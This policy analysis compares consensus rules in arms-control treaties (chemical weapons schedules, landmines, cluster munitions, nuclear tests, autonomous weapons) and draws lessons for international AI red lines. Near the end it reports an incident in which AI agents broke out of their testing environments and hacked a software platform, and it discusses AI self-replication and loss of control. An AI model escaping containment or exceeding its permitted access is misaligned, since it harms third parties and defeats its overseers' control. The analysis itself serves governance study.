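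In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, the most strictly controlled list. Russia, which denied any involvement, made a rival proposal with five parts. One part covered carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had studied during the Cold War. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, trace what followed:

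1. In January 2019, the Executive Council of the treaty's implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), recommended the Western proposal by consensus.
2. In February, it declined to recommend Russia's, because members disagreed over whether the chemicals in the fifth part belonged on the list.
3. In April, Russia formally objected to the Western proposal. This stopped the recommendation from becoming final and sent both proposals to the annual conference of all members.
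4. Russia offered to merge the proposals, but the Western sponsors refused. In September it dropped the fifth part.
5. In November, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

The changes strengthened verification but did not widen the ban, which already covered the use of these chemicals as weapons. Laboratories working with them now had to follow the declaration and inspection rules, except some that made less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year. The new lists took effect in June 2020 and, unlike a CCW protocol, applied to every member.

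Russia got chemicals linked to American research listed, and it probably gave up little. Governments did not have to declare sites they had already dismantled, and in April 2018 Russia had announced plans to demolish the centre where Soviet scientists reportedly developed Novichoks.

The possibility of a vote may also have helped. In June 2018, members had voted, over the opposition of several states, to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. They also voted on the budget the day after adopting the new lists, according to CBW Events' *CW destruction, attribution, a vote on the budget and EC membership* (2019). Russia could therefore delay the Western proposal but could not be sure of stopping it, so the decision is weaker evidence than the three CCW protocols of what a strict consensus rule allows.

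The agreement also had limited effects. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Kelle (2022) asks whether the agreement solved the treaty's compliance problems or only hid them for a while. Two months after the new lists took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Military value to the objectors | Already deployed? | Cost of compliance | Verification | Rival negotiation | Result |
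|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Limited | No, but close to sale | Low | Production hard to check, so left out | None | Adopted |
| Landmines, 1996 | High | Yes, very widely | High, but spread over years | No independent checks | Only a planned meeting | Adopted |
| Unexploded munitions, 2003 | Low, since no weapon was given up | Yes | Moderate, and flexible | No inspections | None | Adopted |
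| Cluster munitions, 2011 | Low for the blocking states, high for producers | Yes | High for producers | Not the main dispute | Yes, and it had produced a ban | Rejected |
| Chemical schedules, 2019 | Low, since their use was already banned | Used in attacks | Low | Inspectors already in place | Rival proposal in the same body | Adopted |

Neither deployment nor ease of verification distinguishes the successes from the failure. It was probably easier to ban blinding lasers before armies had bought them, but the CCW's members also agreed on rules for mines and munitions that were already in wide use. They adopted all three protocols without inspections, although some governments had wanted independent verification of the rules on mines.

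Military value and cost better explain why reluctant powers agreed. On lasers, unexploded munitions and chemicals, they gave up little they wanted to keep. Mines were more valuable, but the governments that wanted them got years to adapt. The failures over biological and autonomous weapons fit this pattern. In 2001 the United States said no changes could make the BWC protocol acceptable, and in 2026 Russia refused even to negotiate.

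But a weapon's military value and the burden of restricting it depend partly on the treaty text, which negotiators can change. A ban on all battlefield lasers would have been a heavy burden for the United States, while a ban on lasers designed to blind was not. Members could therefore strengthen a treaty by consensus when they found a text that reluctant governments could accept and the others still thought worth having. This often took major concessions, such as giving up a production ban on lasers and independent checks on mines.

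The Oslo process persuaded the United States to negotiate on cluster munitions, but once it had produced a treaty, many governments would no longer accept anything weaker. The most informative comparison is with landmines. In both cases, the CCW considered a partial ban on a weapon that major powers valued, with long delays for compliance. Supporters of a full ban accepted the landmine text in 1996, when they had no treaty of their own, but rejected the cluster munitions text in 2011, when most of them had one. Having their own treaty was probably a major reason for the rejection, although the late American amendments and years of ill feeling may also have contributed.

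Five cases cannot establish much more than this. Even if each of the five conditions were either met or unmet, there would be 32 possible combinations, and these cases could cover at most five. The table also has only one failure, so anything unusual about that case looks like a cause.

The ratings were also made with hindsight. In early 1995 an observer might have rated the military value of blinding lasers as high, because the United States was developing several and opposed a ban. It is also easy to overlook proposals that never became a full draft. The CCW's experts spent years on US-proposed rules for anti-vehicle mines, but by the end of 2004 they had not agreed to start negotiations.

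The CCW's three successes also date from between 1995 and 2003, when relations among the major powers were generally better than now. Its members have not adopted a protocol since. The chemical weapons decision is evidence that governments hostile to one another can still agree, but they made that decision in a body where they could also have voted.

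## What happens when states vote or leave the consensus forum?

When a majority votes or moves its work to another forum, it usually gets a treaty, but most of the governments that objected stay out of it. States have done this at least five times in arms control since 1996. A few countries blocked texts on nuclear tests and the arms trade that most major powers supported or tolerated. The main military powers themselves objected on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, as Russia and the United States do on autonomous weapons.

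| Treaty | Blocked forum | Vote or signatures | Major states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Conference on Disarmament | General Assembly: 158 for, 3 against, 5 abstaining | India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; the United States and China never ratified |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | CCW, which agreed only on restrictions | 122 signatures in two days | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
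| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | CCW, which had no negotiating mandate in 2006 | 94 signatures in two days | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | UN conference working by consensus | General Assembly: 154 for, 3 against, 23 abstaining | Russia and India; the United States never ratified |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Conference on Disarmament | UN conference: 122 for, 1 against, 1 abstaining | All nine nuclear-armed states |

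### Outvoting a few objectors

The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from 1994 to 1996. India rejected the final text because it set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and could not take effect unless India ratified it. Under the consensus rule, India's objection stopped the Conference from adopting the treaty or formally passing it on. Australia then submitted the same text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, with only India, Bhutan and Libya voting against.

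The treaty is still not in force thirty years later. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, which are those that took part in the Conference's 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a list that included India. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

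The vote therefore moved the power to block from the treaty's adoption to its entry into force. Any of the Conference's members, about sixty countries, could have stopped the text there. Now any of 44 named countries can stop it from taking effect, and more easily, because a government can block it just by not ratifying. The American Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and no president has asked it to vote again. The draft BWC protocol of 2001 avoided this problem by requiring a certain number of ratifications from each region instead of naming countries.

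Even so, the test ban has had some effect. Its organisation runs about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests, although it cannot inspect a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the vote, but by the end of 2024 only India, Pakistan and North Korea were known to have tested since. The treaty did not cause all of this decline, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had already stopped testing between 1990 and 1992.

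The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, took a similar route with a better result. In 2009, the United States agreed to negotiations on condition that they worked by consensus. A first conference failed in July 2012 when the United States and then Russia asked for more time. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a second conference on 28 March 2013. Five days later, the General Assembly adopted it, with the same three countries voting against. The treaty needed ratification by any fifty countries, and it entered into force in December 2014.

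By the time the Assembly voted, both texts contained concessions that larger states had won in the consensus talks, which probably helps explain the large majorities. The United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty and signed it, but President Trump announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a government that doesn't support a treaty at first may still accept it later.

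### Leaving without the main military powers

In October 1996, five months after the CCW tightened its rules on mines, Canada invited governments to return by the end of the following year to sign a complete ban. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, at a conference whose rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for several exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. Under the CCW's consensus rule it could have blocked any text that lacked them, but in Oslo the other governments refused its requests, and it stayed out of the treaty. Sims (2001) recalled this "robust response" in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* and hoped that BWC members would respond the same way if the Americans tried to derail their protocol.

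The cluster munitions ban took fifteen months, from Norway's first meeting in February 2007 to its adoption in Dublin in May 2008. The United States did not attend, but several of its allies did and secured an article that lets members take part in joint military operations with countries that still use cluster munitions. An absent power can therefore influence a treaty through allies who want to keep working with it.

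The General Assembly voted 113 to 35 in December 2016 to open negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban, and the participants adopted a treaty the next year after only about four weeks of meetings. The Netherlands, the one NATO member that took part, cast the only vote against it. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who helped design the treaty, has since led his country's work on autonomous weapons.

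All three negotiations were much quicker than the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons. The participating governments mostly agreed on the aim, and they could outvote or proceed without those that disagreed. Getting the absent countries to change their behaviour was harder than reaching agreement.

### Effects on countries outside the treaties

The landmine ban is the best evidence that a treaty can influence countries that refuse to join it. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines now counts about a dozen producers. The United States stopped producing them in 1997, and in 2014 it limited their use to the Korean peninsula. But it had already banned exports in 1992, before the treaty existed, and later presidents have loosened and tightened the policy several times.

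The cluster munitions ban may have had a similar effect on industry. The last American manufacturer, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, citing falling orders and the political climate. A year later, the Pentagon dropped its plan to give up older cluster munitions.

War has weakened the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Since then, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. These countries had been willing to give up mines while Russia kept its own, but only as long as an invasion seemed unlikely. The absence of a major power can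 therefore damage a treaty many years after it takes effect.

The nuclear weapons ban has not led any nuclear-armed state to join or reduce its arsenal. But in 2020 the United States took it seriously enough to write to governments that had ratified it, urging them to withdraw. It is hard to tell how much the Arms Trade Treaty has affected sales by countries outside it, because arms exports also depend on wars, sanctions and what buyers can afford.

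### The case for consensus and the replies

Supporters of consensus argue that rules about a weapon matter most for the countries that own it, so those countries need to be in the talks. Landmines also provide good evidence for this view, since the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have all accepted the CCW's amended protocol on mines but none has joined the ban. If supporters of a ban had blocked the weaker text in 1996, these five countries' mines might be restricted only by the 1980 rules and the general law of armed conflict.

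Governments also defend consensus as protection for minorities. A state that loses a vote on its own security may refuse to comply, and if many states refuse, that can damage the agreement. Russia, for example, has never accepted the 2018 vote on identifying who was behind chemical attacks and rejects the investigators' findings.

That vote affected every member of an existing organisation. The argument is much weaker for a new treaty, because an outvoted state need not join it. That state may still face political pressure, but consensus gives it no right to stop others from criticising its weapons.

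Some critics want to keep consensus as a working method but not as a veto. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 3*, argues that delegations should use it to bring positions together and that the CCW wrongly treats it as unanimity. Ireland made a similar complaint in 2021, after other states blocked its proposal for informal consultations on incendiary weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), Ireland found it "deeply concerning" that consensus had given a veto to "a small number of states". These complaints apply especially well to procedural disputes, since a consultation would not have required any government to give up a weapon.

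The case for accepting delay to keep the owners present depends on whether they might eventually agree. They agreed in 1995, 1996 and 2003, after others had changed the texts to suit them. Russia and the United States have not yet accepted binding rules on autonomous weapons in any form, and in September 2026 they removed safeguards even from a non-binding text.

Getting these countries to join still matters, because countries outside a treaty face shame only if people can tell when they use the weapon. Investigators can dig up a mine or photograph an unexploded bomblet. But a drone strike may look the same whether a person or a computer chose the target, and a government can say that a person did. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore probably restrain outsiders less than the landmine ban has.

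A treaty could still limit how far the weapons spread even if the largest producers stayed out. Ambassador Kmentt predicts in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* (2026) that manufacturers will sell autonomous weapons at fairly low prices and that the weapons will "proliferate easily", including to armed groups. If a hundred countries agreed not to buy or transfer certain types, producers would have fewer customers. But countries that fear a neighbour with such weapons might refuse to join, or might leave when the danger grew, as Finland and Poland left the mine ban treaty.

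### Four years of General Assembly resolutions

Supporters of a treaty have already taken the issue of autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2022, seventy states backed a joint statement. The following year, Austria and ten other countries presented the first resolution. These eleven countries included six of the seven governments that proposed treaty negotiations to the CCW in 2026.

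Kmentt gives several reasons for using the Assembly. Many countries, particularly in Asia, do not belong to the CCW, and others cannot afford to follow its meetings. The expert group also concentrates on the law of armed conflict, which leaves little time for human rights, the spread of the weapons to armed groups, or the risk that machines will escalate a crisis. He also wanted the Assembly to put pressure on the CCW, but did not present the Assembly as a replacement.

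The Assembly's First Committee votes on each resolution before the full Assembly does.

| Year | First Committee: for–against–abstaining | Full Assembly: for–against–abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Collect governments' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Hold informal talks open to all UN members |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Finish the CCW's draft elements, with a view to negotiations |
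| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Committee vote only | Move to negotiations in the CCW |

In the first committee vote, in 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution, and China, Israel, Iran and North Korea were among those abstaining, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The United States voted in favour. By October 2026, Løvold reports, the United States, Israel and North Korea had joined Russia and Belarus in voting against, and India no longer opposed the resolution. The number of opponents was the same as in 2023, but now included two more countries with advanced weapons industries.

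The 2023 resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to gather opinions but did not start treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) cited the final vote that December in calling for such negotiations. Many governments and campaign groups complained in their replies to the Secretary-General that the CCW experts had made no notable progress, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

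The full General Assembly approved the 2024 resolution that December with 166 votes in favour, which Human Rights Watch described as a record. The resolution led to informal consultations in New York the next year, the first UN talks on the subject to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The consultations had no mandate to negotiate, but Kmentt says they let the chair of the CCW experts hear from a wider range of countries.

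In 2025, supporters of a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons asked the CCW to complete its draft elements "with a view to future negotiations" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The resolution took note of the Secretary-General's calls to begin negotiating a legally binding agreement but did not make the same demand itself. In the final vote, 164 states were in favour (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

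The 2026 text asked for considerably more than the 2023 one, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", yet it received nearly the same number of votes in committee. The phrase does not specify a binding instrument, so a government could vote for it and later prefer voluntary guidelines. This may be one reason 163 countries supported the resolution in October while campaigners could count only 98 at the CCW conference in November. Another is that the CCW has only 128 parties.

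General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and all four left any treaty negotiations to the CCW. The Assembly could have set up its own conference, as it did on nuclear weapons in 2016 with only 113 votes. Supporters had far more votes than that, but they still sought negotiations in the CCW, where either Russia or the United States could block them.

The objecting states may have encouraged this choice. CCW members agreed on a three-year mandate in November 2023, two weeks after the first committee vote. Stop Killer Robots claimed in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the mandate's length was meant to hold back work in the General Assembly. The campaign had no access to governments' private reasons, and an ordinary expert group might also need three years. But the mandate gave governments a reason to wait until 2026, and most of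 them waited.

### Proposals after November 2026

CCW members failed to agree on a treaty mandate in November, which has revived the idea of leaving the forum. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency, thinks the states most committed to a treaty are increasingly prepared to negotiate elsewhere if the CCW stays blocked. In an interview for *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), he compares this possibility with the Oslo process on cluster munitions. He expects the decision to depend on what the experts produce in 2027 and 2028 and whether the majority has the political will to move.

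Campaigners see less reason to wait. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that governments had settled for a fourteenth year of talk, according to the Associated Press. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had urged states to start negotiations that year by any available route, without letting objectors block them. Belgium had warned in October that failure would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW.

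Similar warnings in the past have not led governments to leave. After the 2021 review conference, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, thought an outside process was "now likely". A year later, Human Rights Watch's *Alternative Processes for Negotiating a Killer Robots Treaty* (2022) urged governments to start one based on earlier humanitarian treaties. In 2023, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* called for a "more democratic forum". Governments held conferences outside the CCW, including one in Costa Rica in February 2023, but none of these conferences opened treaty negotiations.

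They have three main ways to do so now.

The campaign's fallback is Article 8 of the CCW. A state would send a written proposal for a protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who would ask all parties for their views. If at least 65 of the 128 agreed, the UN would have to convene a conference, which countries outside the CCW could also attend. The 66 parties on the campaign's August list are one more than needed, but some of them might hesitate to call a conference against American and Russian wishes. Because Article 8 sets no voting threshold for decisions at the conference, Russia could insist on consensus there too. Supporters would have to settle the voting rule at the start, when the objectors would have the most reason to fight over it.

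The General Assembly could instead create a negotiating conference that can vote. The four resolutions suggest that enough countries care about the subject, but asking the CCW to negotiate is much easier for a government than starting talks over American objections. France, Germany and Italy wanted a negotiating mandate in the CCW, but all three stayed away from the nuclear weapons conference in 2017. They had nuclear interests to protect then, so they might behave differently on autonomous weapons. Their participation would matter because they have significant arms industries, and the treaty would then bind countries that might otherwise make the weapons.

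A smaller group could also call its own conference, as Canada and Norway did, and admit only governments that accept the conference's basic aim. Its rules could allow a vote. This would probably be the fastest route, but it would start with the fewest countries. NATO members would probably want to keep the right to fight alongside American forces, as they did in the cluster munitions treaty. For autonomous weapons, such an exception might have to cover shared software and targeting data, which would be much harder to separate from the banned activity than another country's bombs.

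States could also agree on measures short of a treaty. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that a "ban or bust" debate may hide points on which governments already agree. A group of countries could, for example, publish common rules for buying and testing weapons without waiting for a treaty. That would be easier than a ban, but a later government could drop the rules without breaking a legal obligation.

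Waiting for the CCW would also delay any treaty. If governments left only after the experts reported in late 2028, and then worked as fast as the negotiators of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, they would have a treaty around the end of 2029. Those two treaties took fifteen to twenty months from signature to entry into force, so the new rules would probably not apply before 2031.

Governments that left would also have to decide which draft to use. Sims noted that if supporters of the BWC protocol went ahead alone, critics could say they might have agreed on it years earlier, with "less fuss and more substance". He thought the criticism unfair, since those supporters had made concessions to bring more countries in. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty face the same problem. The text that the experts adopted in September 2026 reflects American and Russian demands, and there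 is little reason to keep those concessions in a treaty that neither country will join. Supporters could return to the December 2025 draft, which still contained stronger language on predictability, or write new rules on weapons that target people. But the September text has the advantage that all the CCW's members accepted it, including the United States and Russia.

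## What do these cases warn about AI red lines?

Governments that begin with a weak AI agreement should not count on tightening it later. In the talks on biological and autonomous weapons, states that opposed stronger rules withheld their consent for years. AI is also changing quickly, so a limit that looks adequate at signing could soon offer much less protection. But the comparison with weapons is imperfect, because private companies build the most advanced AI and rival governments may all fear losing control of it.

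### What campaigners want

The best-known proposal is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run it. The call urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

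The campaign does not endorse particular red lines, but it gives examples of two kinds. Some would restrict how people use AI, for instance by banning mass surveillance or the delegation of nuclear launch decisions to a machine. Others would restrict what AI systems can do, for instance by barring them from copying or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation. The campaign wants any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it.

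Some proposals go further. More than 60 organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on the most advanced AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid members from developing superintelligence "by any means".

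In September 2026 the campaign's organisers turned to a more specific danger, AI that improves itself. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) complains that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits" for such systems. It asks governments to replace these limits with a common threshold that independent inspectors can verify, and to open negotiations immediately.

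### How governments and the UN have responded

By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any red lines of this kind, although they had discussed AI risks far more than before. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that September's General Assembly debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

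A leaders' statement on 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), came closest to what the campaign wanted. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. They did not propose giving it the power to block a model's release. Neither the United States nor China signed the statement.

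Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines on AI at the Human Rights Council in September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even if states meet his deadline, the framework will arrive almost a year later than the campaign had hoped.

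| Forum | What happened in 2026 | How it decides | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Widespread calls for safeguards in the September debate | Majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions | Resolutions on AI would be recommendations |
| Security Council | First meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI | Nine of 15 votes, with no veto by a permanent member | Can bind all states |
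| Human Rights Council | Türk's call for red lines | Majority vote | Recommendations |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First meeting, in Geneva in July | A forum for discussion | None |
| Leaders' statement | Call for testing and a possible new institution | Each leader chooses whether to sign | None |
| US–China talks | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments must agree | Political commitments so far |

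None of these forums can impose a limit on the United States or China against its will. The Security Council can bind other states, but both countries have a veto there. They can lose a vote in the General Assembly, but they can ignore the result.

The American government has said that it does not want international control of AI. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States had objected to the 2025 resolution on military AI on similar grounds.

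### The warning as an argument

The warning rests on three premises:

1. A first agreement will contain only what the leading AI states accept.
2. Tightening it later will need their consent.
3. AI capabilities will change faster than the agreement's terms.

If all three are true, the first terms may last for decades while the protection they give shrinks.

The BWC, essentially a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union, supports the first premise, as does the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which followed a new Pentagon policy. The landmine and cluster munitions bans began with stricter terms, but the main military powers stayed out of them.

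The United States and China have shown what they might accept on AI. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, although Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

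In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement in a television interview (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Bessent said it covers a "major military operation", which might not include a single drone strike. That same week in Geneva, the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. A first AI agreement based on these commitments would probably restrict little that either government wants to do.

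The second premise is true of both weapons treaties, even where members can vote, because an outvoted state can decline the new duties. An AI treaty could allow changes to its terms without every member's consent, but the leading states would have to agree to that at the start.

Reluctant governments can still agree to tighter rules, as they did under the CCW in 1995, 1996 and 2003, usually because they had to give up little or had years to adapt. A limit on the most advanced AI would require the leading states to give up much more. Bessent has called American companies' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government with that view would probably resist any restriction that let its rival catch up.

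The BWC also shows that one state's change of mind may not be enough. China now calls for a binding protocol, but the United States remains wary of one. An AI agreement might likewise need several governments to be willing at the same time.

The two cases give mixed support to the third premise. Autonomous weapons support it, because the technology advanced while CCW members argued over mandates. But the BWC's ban has not gone out of date in the same way, because it covers new organisms as well as old ones. How quickly an AI agreement goes out of date will depend largely on how governments define what they ban.

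### One red line written in three ways

To prevent AI from helping people make biological weapons, governments could limit the computing power developers use to train a model, ban models that show a dangerous ability in tests, or ban AI work with a hostile purpose.

A limit on computing power is the easiest to state. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such a limit would not stop AI from improving, because developers would find better training methods and data. Suppose the limit is 10^26 arithmetic operations, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. Members would have to lower the limit to that figure to keep the protection they started with. If they met only every five years, as BWC members do at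 review conferences, their limit would be 243 times too high by the first meeting. The threefold rate is an assumption, but any steady improvement would weaken a fixed limit.

Under the weapons treaties, a state can keep its existing obligations unchanged just by refusing new terms. If an AI treaty set a fixed computing limit, a state would benefit more each year from refusing to tighten it, because the same limit would allow it to build increasingly capable models.

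Governments could instead ban the release of any model that scores above a set level on a test of dangerous biological skills. This would cover both efficient and inefficient models. But the test could go out of date, because questions leak, developers learn what it measures, and users can connect a released model to tools that the testers did not try. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, calls for investment in testing methods so that they keep pace with AI. If a treaty's text specified a test, however, members might need everyone's agreement to replace it. The chemical weapons schedules are a discouraging precedent, since members did not change them for 22 years.

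The third version would copy the BWC's general purpose criterion, which bans biological agents according to their purpose. Governments would promise never to develop or supply types of AI systems that have no justification for peaceful purposes. Members would not have to update this ban for new models or training methods, so a government could not make it obsolete by blocking amendments.

But inspectors would have trouble checking compliance. A model that designs proteins for medicines might also help someone design a toxin, so inspectors would have to judge what the developer intended, as they would at a vaccine plant. As models became more capable, more of them would have both peaceful and hostile uses, and inspectors would need better methods to tell lawful projects from unlawful ones. If governments couldn't agree on those methods, the ban would be in roughly the position the BWC has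 been in for fifty years, still covering the right things but giving its members less reason to trust one another.

| Type of ban | How it ages | What inspectors must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training computation | Quickly, as methods improve | How much computing a developer used |
| Limit on tested ability | As tests leak and users add tools | What the model can do |
| Ban by purpose | Slowly | What the developer intended |

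A ban by purpose also fails to cover a developer with good intentions whose system becomes dangerous, a weakness that matters less for biological weapons. The Center on International Cooperation describes a UN scientific panel's account of an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. A rule against hostile purposes would not have applied to OpenAI's tests. To prevent loss of control, governments would have to ban abilities or outcomes, so they could not rely on the BWC's wording alone. The superintelligence treaty's phrase "by any means" bans an outcome. Like a ban by purpose, it should still apply as technology changes, but inspectors would have to judge how close a project was to superintelligence before it got there.

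Governments could combine a broad ban with technical limits that they update more often. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this with its schedules, and in 1998 Tucker proposed something similar for the BWC. Members would still need to agree on the updates, but a delay would weaken inspections without narrowing the ban.

### Where the comparison holds

Biotechnology and AI both have important peaceful uses that are hard to separate from the dangerous ones. The campaign's suggested line on cyberattacks, for instance, mentions systems that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. A company might use the same system to find and fix flaws in its own software. A strict ban would prevent useful work, while an exception for defence would give a violator an excuse.

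Trade secrets are likely to cause disputes too, as they did in the talks on the BWC protocol. AI companies have valuable secrets in their training methods and their models, which a thief could copy. The leaders' statement of September 2026 would give evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks", but companies and evaluators may disagree about what is sufficient. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect want auditors to decide what to test and to be free to publish their findings. BWC negotiators never agreed to anything so intrusive, even for investigations of suspected weapons work.

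The most advanced AI also comes from very few countries, led by the United States and China. Underdal's remark that only an indispensable state has a real veto therefore applies to both, as it did to the United States in 2001. A treaty without them could not limit the models that worry its supporters most, and American companies might object to one that left out their Chinese competitors.

### Where it may fail

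In the weapons cases, governments were mostly protecting their own armed forces and laboratories. But private companies build the most advanced AI, and some have accepted limits that no treaty requires. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, calls for halting development of a model whose cyberattack ability is above a critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that companies and governments pledged in Paris on 9 November to test powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings about serious incidents.

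These commitments can change faster than a treaty because a company does not need permission from 127 other parties to adopt a stricter rule. It can also drop a rule without their permission, and may do so under commercial pressure. A government can make such rules binding at home without waiting for an international agreement, but it may hesitate if it thinks foreign companies will gain an advantage.

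Computing hardware could make AI easier to verify than biology. A 50-litre fermenter fits in a small room, while developers train the most advanced models in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Finke notes that the fastest of these facilities to be built took about four months, so other states would probably have some warning. He also discusses proposals for AI hardware that requires a digital key from every treaty member, so any member could stop the others' AI development by withholding its key. BWC members have never had such a means of enforcement.

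This advantage may not last. If better methods reduce the computing needed for dangerous abilities, smaller data centres will matter and inspectors will have more sites to watch. The United States also already uses hardware controls against China by restricting its access to advanced chips, and Bessent says China is trying to build its own. If China depended less on foreign chips, it would have less to fear from an agreement's enforcement, and it might suspect that inspections were another way to hold it back.

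The most hopeful difference is that neither the United States nor China would benefit from an AI system that escaped everyone's control. In arms control, a government may want a weapon while wanting its rival to give it up. If both governments thought a certain kind of AI was too dangerous for anyone to build, each would have a reason not to build it, even without a promise from the other. In the earlier model, both would want a treaty stronger than zero. Finke assumes a fear of AI comparable to the fear of nuclear war in the 1960s, which he argues led states to accept international inspections they would otherwise have found too intrusive.

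The US–China incident channel and the planned exchanges on testing are some evidence of shared concern. But agreeing to warn each other about accidents is much easier than agreeing not to build something. Even a frightened government might decide to go faster because it believes that its own companies are careful and its rival's are not. Trump's promise to encourage AI and "not rein it in" suggests that the American government is not yet frightened enough to accept international limits.

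### What proponents reply

Supporters of red lines see an advantage in asking for little at first. The Global Call for AI Red Lines describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree. The campaign means that even rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, though critics of consensus use the same phrase as a complaint. A narrow ban on AI control of nuclear launches, for example, would be worth having even if governments never extended it.

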